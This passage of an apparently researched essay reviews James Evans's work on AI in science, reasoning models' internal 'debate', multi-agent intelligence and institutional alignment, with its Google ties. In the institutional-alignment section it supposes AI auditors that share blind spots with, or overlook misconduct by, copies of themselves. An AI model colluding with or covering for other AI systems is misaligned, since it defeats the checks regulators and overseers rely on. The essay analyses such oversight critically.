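UChicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* gives the citation figure as 4.85 and rounds the difference in time to 1.4 years. In physics, AI users received an average of 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for other scientists, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). AI papers also had fewer authors, mainly because they had fewer junior authors.

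To measure the spread of topics, the researchers used another language model to place whole papers in an embedding with 768 dimensions. In each field, they took 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, found the centre of each group and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of a paper, c is the average position of the group, and KE is what they call "knowledge extent". They repeated this 1,000 times. The 4.63 per cent is the difference between the median distances, not the drop in the number of topics scientists studied. Each distance depends on a single outlying paper, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure that depends on how all the papers are distributed. The narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

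Engagement measures how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other, as a share of the possible citations between them. If five papers cite an article, there can be at most ten citations between them, so three citations would give an engagement of 30 per cent. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI creates "lonely crowds", in which scientists work on the same popular problems without building on each other's work. However, they found that papers citing AI work covered slightly more varied topics than papers citing other work. The lower engagement may simply mean that AI methods attract users from different specialties, who have little reason to cite one another.

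### How much of the difference is due to AI

The large differences between individual scientists partly reflect which scientists adopt AI. The study's career analysis counts scientists as AI users if they have published at least one AI paper, so those who publish more are more likely to qualify. If AI papers occurred at random, about 4 per cent of scientists with five papers would have at least one, compared with 31 per cent of those with fifty.

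Hao and colleagues tried to account for such differences by comparing scientists with similar early careers. They matched 11,019 scientists who began using AI in their third year with 1,926 who had received similar numbers of citations by then but never used it. By their tenth year, the AI users were receiving 24 per cent more citations. In a similar comparison of productivity, AI users published 10 per cent more papers. These are better estimates of AI's effect than the much larger headline figures. They could still be too high if, for example, scientists tended to take up AI when they joined better-funded laboratories. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI caused the advantage.

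Most of the data also predate modern language models. Only 4.8 million of the 41.3 million papers are from 2023 or later, and the most common methods across the whole period include principal component analysis, a data-simplifying technique that many scientists would call ordinary statistics. The career analysis leaves out anyone who published after 2022, so it provides almost no evidence about the effect of tools such as ChatGPT. The other analyses showed the same patterns when repeated with only papers from 2023 onwards, though with less statistical certainty.

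The evidence that AI papers are more alike is stronger than the evidence that AI has narrowed science. AI papers are less than 1 per cent of the total, and they can reduce the range of research only if scientists neglect other topics to write them. A language model may also rate papers that share any method as similar because their abstracts use the same terms. Comparing AI papers with papers that use another popular method would help to separate this from a real effect of AI.

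Hao and colleagues checked several other explanations for the narrowing, and it remained when they compared topics with similar levels of funding or citations. They also found that AI was more common in topics with more data, and that this relationship had strengthened over time. But they estimated the amount of data from how often papers used words such as "dataset", which AI papers probably use more than others.

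The study excludes mathematics and computer science because researchers in those fields develop AI methods themselves, but AI produced major results in both fields in 2026. Proving a theorem does not require a large collection of observations, so AI may not push mathematicians towards data-rich topics the way Evans and his colleagues think it pushes natural scientists.

### Other evidence and new kinds of data

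Later research partly supports the study. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, used a different method to identify AI research among 227 million works from all fields. They too found that this research was concentrated in a few topics and more likely to be cited. Journals were more likely to retract it, except in some physical sciences and engineering fields.

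Other researchers have found that AI makes science more varied in some ways. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top tenth on measures that combine novelty and citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining existing knowledge in unusual ways, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem were better at introducing new concepts. This is compatible with Evans's result, since many papers can each combine knowledge in an unusual way and still cover similar topics. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that scientists who used language models drew on more diverse earlier research.

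AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, is a more direct counterexample. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a study by Hill and Stein, which found that AlphaFold2's release increased basic research on proteins with no known structure, relative to those with known structures. In this case, AI made neglected subjects easier to study by supplying missing information.

Evans and his co-authors similarly recommend AI systems that extend scientists' "sensory and experimental capacity" and help them collect new types of data in areas they could not previously study. They argue that major discoveries have usually come from new ways of observing nature, while current AI mostly analyses existing data. They also want scientists to have incentives to collect new types of data, since existing rewards favour well-studied topics. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist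 and journalist Tim Requarth argues more generally that funders and companies are trying to speed science up with AI without asking what is slowing it down.

In a late 2025 article in *Science*, Evans and Eamon Duede, a philosopher at Purdue University, considered how AI may affect scientific understanding. Duede had argued in "Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery" (2023) that scientists can make good use of AI models whose workings they do not understand. They can take an idea from a model and test it in the usual way. For instance, a laboratory could check one of Sourati and Evans's predictions that a material is ferroelectric without knowing how the program produced it. If the test confirmed the prediction, scientists would still have to work out why the material is ferroelectric.

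## Work with Google and public arguments about AI, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, Evans also wrote about what large models are, how they reason and how societies should govern them. He wrote some of this with colleagues at Google, which has a large commercial stake in the answers.

### The Google team

Evans works with Paradigms of Intelligence, a team founded by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president. The team does basic research on AI and related subjects such as evolution, social behaviour and artificial life, according to Google Research's *Blaise Aguera y Arcas*. Evans told Carroll that he mostly works on collective intelligence there, using ideas about diverse groups to build AI. The podcast's biography lists him as a "Visiting Faculty Researcher at Google".

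Evans's role with Google probably began between 2021 and 2024. His 2019 curriculum vitae does not mention Google, and neither does a 2021 conference biography that lists his University of Chicago and Santa Fe posts. The earliest sign of the connection is *Computational Life* (2024), which he co-wrote with members of the team. They let random computer programs interact and modify one another, and programs that copied themselves tended to appear even though nothing in the set-up rewarded copying. Neither Evans nor Google appears to have said publicly when the role began, what its terms are or whether Google pays him.

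### Large models as cultural and social technologies

In March 2025, Evans, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the statistician Cosma Shalizi published *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* in *Science*. They argued that people should stop thinking of large models mainly as intelligent agents. A large model resembles writing or print because it gives people access to what others have recorded, and it resembles a market or a bureaucracy because it reorganises that information. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

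The comparison with prices comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Buyers do not need to know how a product is made or who else wants it, because the price condenses those facts into one number. Bureaucracies condense information in a similar way, through categories and statistics. Such summaries always leave something out, and the omissions can be harmful. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few key variables and gave little attention to the housing market.

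A large model condenses a vast amount of text and images, and is least accurate on subjects that are rare in its training data. Farrell and colleagues therefore thought large models might make culture more uniform. They also expected conflict over money between the people who produce information and the companies that distribute it. Societies had tempered earlier technologies with institutions such as libel law, peer review and deposit insurance, but only after sustained effort.

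Their boldest claim was that large models were "fundamentally different from intelligent agents" and that "scaling", or training existing designs with more data and computing power, would not change this. They were rejecting the idea that scaling would soon produce agents with general intelligence. In their account, an agent acts on a changing world, revises its understanding of that world and designs new goals. They accepted that an artificial system might do all this one day, but thought existing ones were very far from it.

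That was in early 2025. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved famous mathematical conjectures. Evans acknowledged some of this change in July 2026 in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026), which described an "explosion" in agents doing technical work and cited company data on models that had begun to help build their successors.

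"Very far" is no longer a fair description of such systems. The narrower claim about scaling is harder to judge, because developers also trained models by reinforcement learning and connected them to tools. People still set most of the goals that agents pursue. The comparison with print and markets still partly holds, since an agent trained on human writing passes on and reorganises what people know. But the comparison now leaves out much of what matters about AI, because an agent, unlike a printed book, can do a day's work by itself.

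Farrell and colleagues also wrote that models make false statements because they have no conception of truth and simply generate likely text. Developers were already training reasoning models to reach correct answers, but the article barely discussed these models, which became the subject of Evans's next major AI project.

### Debate inside reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), Evans, Agüera y Arcas and three co-authors proposed that these models do well partly because their chains of thought resemble a debate between different perspectives. They call this a society of thought.

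The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Two of the ordinary models share a base model with one of the reasoning models, which allows a close comparison. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the question-and-answer exchanges, shifts in perspective, conflicts between perspectives and reconciliations of perspectives in each chain of thought.

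With the problem and the length of the chain held constant, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer a question, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. The differences for QwQ-32B were 46 and 38 points. Ordinary models of every size rarely did these things. DeepSeek-R1 did them more often on harder problems.

The judge also divided each chain into perspectives and gave each one a personality score and a field of expertise. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven perspectives. One suggested new wording, and another objected to a phrase that added an idea missing from the original. To check the judge, the researchers gave it 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. It attributed 82 per cent of the text to the right person with two speakers and 69 per cent with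 four. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a detailed review on the forum LessWrong, finds this check convincing but points out that the personality scores were less well validated.

Kim and colleagues tested whether debate improves reasoning, because a correlation between debate and accuracy does not show that it does. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and, from the 32,768 resulting features, chose one that is active on words such as "Oh!" when people express surprise or realisation in conversation.

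They then amplified or suppressed this feature while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model normally solved 27.1 per cent of the puzzles, but it solved 54.8 per cent with the feature amplified and 23.8 per cent with it suppressed. All four conversational behaviours increased when the feature was amplified and decreased when it was suppressed.

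The doubled accuracy comes from one feature that the researchers selected by hand. Amplifying a random conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than amplifying a random feature of another kind.

The results of suppressing the feature are also evidence that debate is not the whole explanation. Amplifying the feature added about 1.2 shifts of perspective and 1.1 conflicts to each chain, while suppressing it removed about 1.0 and 1.3. These changes are similar in size, but accuracy rose by 28 points with amplification and fell by only 3 with suppression. Changes in how often the model checked its answer matched the changes in accuracy somewhat better, with 5.8 more checks under amplification and 2.3 fewer under suppression. However, in the paper's own statistical model, checking and similar habits account for less than a quarter of the improvement. According to the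 LessWrong review, some unknown process inside the model could be producing both the debate and the better answers.

The training experiments are stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent over 250 steps. Its output also contained more self-questioning and more conflicts between perspectives, although neither earned a reward.

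In another experiment, they first trained copies of the model on worked examples written either as a dialogue or as a monologue, with the same problems and correct answers. They repeated this with a second small model:

| Model and stage of training | Accuracy after dialogue examples | Accuracy after monologue examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | about 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
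| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | about 18% |

Dialogue clearly helped both models learn faster. But the two versions of Qwen ended with almost the same accuracy, as noted in the LessWrong review, so only the Llama results suggest a lasting advantage. Dialogue examples about arithmetic also helped a model learn to spot false political headlines. The researchers compared that model with one that had seen no examples, so monologue examples might have helped as much. The Qwen and Llama models each have about 3 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, and larger models may behave differently.

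*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) warns that people attribute human traits to language models without noticing, although such analogies have also led to useful methods. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a chain of thought is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), connected their results with an older view of language models as "simulators". A simpler possibility is that the models learned to use words such as "wait" and "but" because they help with reasoning.

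### The case against a single superintelligence

Evans next applied the idea to whole societies of people and machines, working with Agüera y Arcas and Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego. Their *Science* article, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), rejects the view that AI will become a single mind that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses humanity.

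They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing and bureaucracy coordinated work that no single participant understood. A Sumerian scribe could record grain without knowing how the accounts served the wider economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. They write that policies built around a single superintelligence are "aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist".

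This history is a weak guide to AI. Human brains changed little as writing and bureaucracy spread, so most of the improvement had to come from social organisation, but developers can greatly improve an individual AI model within months. The evidence from reasoning models is also ambiguous, because a model that can generate its own debate needs other minds less. Evans and colleagues also overstate that evidence when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage". According to the LessWrong review, social behaviours account for only about 20 per cent of the advantage in the January paper's statistical analysis.

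Having many agents also does not guarantee that power will be widely shared. One company could run millions of copies of a single model, and if those copies pursued the same goals, most of the worries about a single superintelligence would still apply.

### Institutional alignment

Developers commonly align models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and argue that the method cannot work for billions of agents. They propose institutional alignment, which would govern agents' behavior through roles, rules and mutual checks. A courtroom works because the judge, attorneys and jury have defined roles, regardless of who fills them. Similarly, they argue, an agent's identity should matter less than whether it can perform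 its role.

They propose that AI systems audit one another. A labour department's AI could check whether a company's hiring algorithm disadvantages particular groups, and a court's AI could check whether the executive branch's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. They warn that without such systems, financial regulators would be using spreadsheets to look for collusion between AI trading platforms. People would fill some of the roles alongside the AI agents.

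These checks work only if the auditor does not share the faults of the system it examines. Suppose an auditor misses 10 per cent of violations. If a second auditor has the same error rate but makes independent mistakes, only 1 per cent of violations will get past both. If the second is a copy with the same blind spots, 10 per cent still will. A copy may also be willing to overlook another copy's misconduct.

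Using many agents does not by itself solve this problem. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites research in which groups of AI agents developed collective biases, and other work linking dense communication between agents to early agreement on scientific ideas. Evans's earlier finding that centralised research communities produce less replicable results raises a similar concern.

It matters who fills each role in a human court, so a judge with a personal interest in a case has to step aside. An AI version of that rule would require regulators to know which model each agent runs on and who trained it. Evans and colleagues partly address the problem by calling for government systems with "distinct, explicitly invested values", such as equity and due process. But two systems with different instructions can still share a base model and its weaknesses, so different values alone would not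 make them independent.

Institutional alignment also cannot replace training, because rules constrain only agents that follow them or that someone can punish. Evans and colleagues cite Constitutional AI as a precedent for digital institutions, but it is itself a way of training a model, using written principles and AI feedback. Their proposal makes more sense as an addition to training, and they report no experiment that tests it.

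All three authors list the Google team as an affiliation. Google could benefit if governments worried less about superintelligence, although in the article the three also ask governments to build AI systems that would audit companies.

The 2026 article is only partly consistent with the 2025 one. Both describe large models as condensed human culture, reject the usual picture of superintelligence and propose controlling AI through institutions. The 2025 article even suggested "society-like" groups of models that debate one another. However, it described talk of models as agents as a basic mistake, while the 2026 article predicts that most participants in the next intelligence explosion will be "non-biological" minds. The 2025 article did allow for agents in the future, which explains some of the change. Evans is the only author the two articles share, and the 2026 article cites the earlier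 one without discussing the difference.

### Preparing society for AI

The July 2026 essay with Glen Weyl and Chris White, who both lead research groups at Microsoft, appeared in *Noema*. A coalition of 23 people contributed to it. The authors argue that companies and governments spend heavily on making AI more capable, and some effort on aligning it with human values, but very little on preparing society to use it. They call this preparation "reverse alignment", and warn of three results if societies neglect it:

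- **Productivity without prosperity:** companies reorganise work faster than people can retrain or change jobs, so workers do not share in the gains.
- **Execution without verification:** AI produces text, images and code faster than people can check them.
- **Capacity without constraint:** governments and large organisations gain power to monitor people, while rights of appeal fail to keep up.

Weyl and colleagues propose, among other things, digital credentials that let people prove they are human without revealing who they are, permanent records of government decisions made with AI, and payments to people whose work trains it. They suggest dividing the payments using information AI companies already have about how much each source of data improves a model. This information could help set a price for a large collection, but would not easily show what one writer or photographer had contributed.

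Their plan for trust between agents improves on the *Science* article. Agents would begin with small exchanges, build up a record and gain access to more as their reputation grew. An agent's identity therefore matters a great deal, whereas the earlier article had played it down. The standards would work across companies so that the largest platforms could not keep most of the benefit, which could limit the advantages of both Google and Microsoft. But reputation is harder to use for software than for people because a company can update or copy an agent, and a good record may then be a poor guide to the new version.

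The essay draws on historical cases such as the creation of the World Bank and Taiwan's online public consultations. It acknowledges that some ambitious projects did harm or failed. India's digital identity system brought banking to hundreds of millions of people, but authentication failures denied food and pensions to some of the poorest. Evans, Weyl and others discussed the proposals in August at RadicalxChange's event *Reverse Alignment* (2026).

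### Who pays for social science

On 6 September 2026, *The New York Times* published *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart*, an opinion article by Farrell, Gopnik and Evans. They wrote that social science grew out of efforts to understand the Industrial Revolution, and that societies need similar research on AI. But the Trump administration had cut federal funding for the social and behavioural sciences, while private money for some AI research grew rapidly. Many social scientists had left universities for AI companies, which the three described as "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". They called for research that starts from the public interest.

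Six days later, Farrell (2026) went further in a post titled *How should social science think about AI?*, and made clear that Evans and Gopnik might not agree with him. He suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic fund social science partly to make building AI infrastructure, which is unpopular in the United States, more acceptable. He also called OpenAI's conduct towards an outside mathematician "predatory".

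Evans had studied a similar question in his 2010 article on plant biology, where he found that company money drew academics towards less familiar topics. The conflict of interest is more serious when AI companies fund research on AI's effects, because they have a direct stake in the conclusions.

Evans is a researcher at Google, according to his *Noema* biography, so he has first-hand knowledge of this conflict but is also exposed to it. Readers need to know about the connection, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The society-of-thought paper is an example of the movement of researchers that he and his co-authors described, since its lead author, Junsol Kim of the University of Chicago, did the work as a student researcher at Google.
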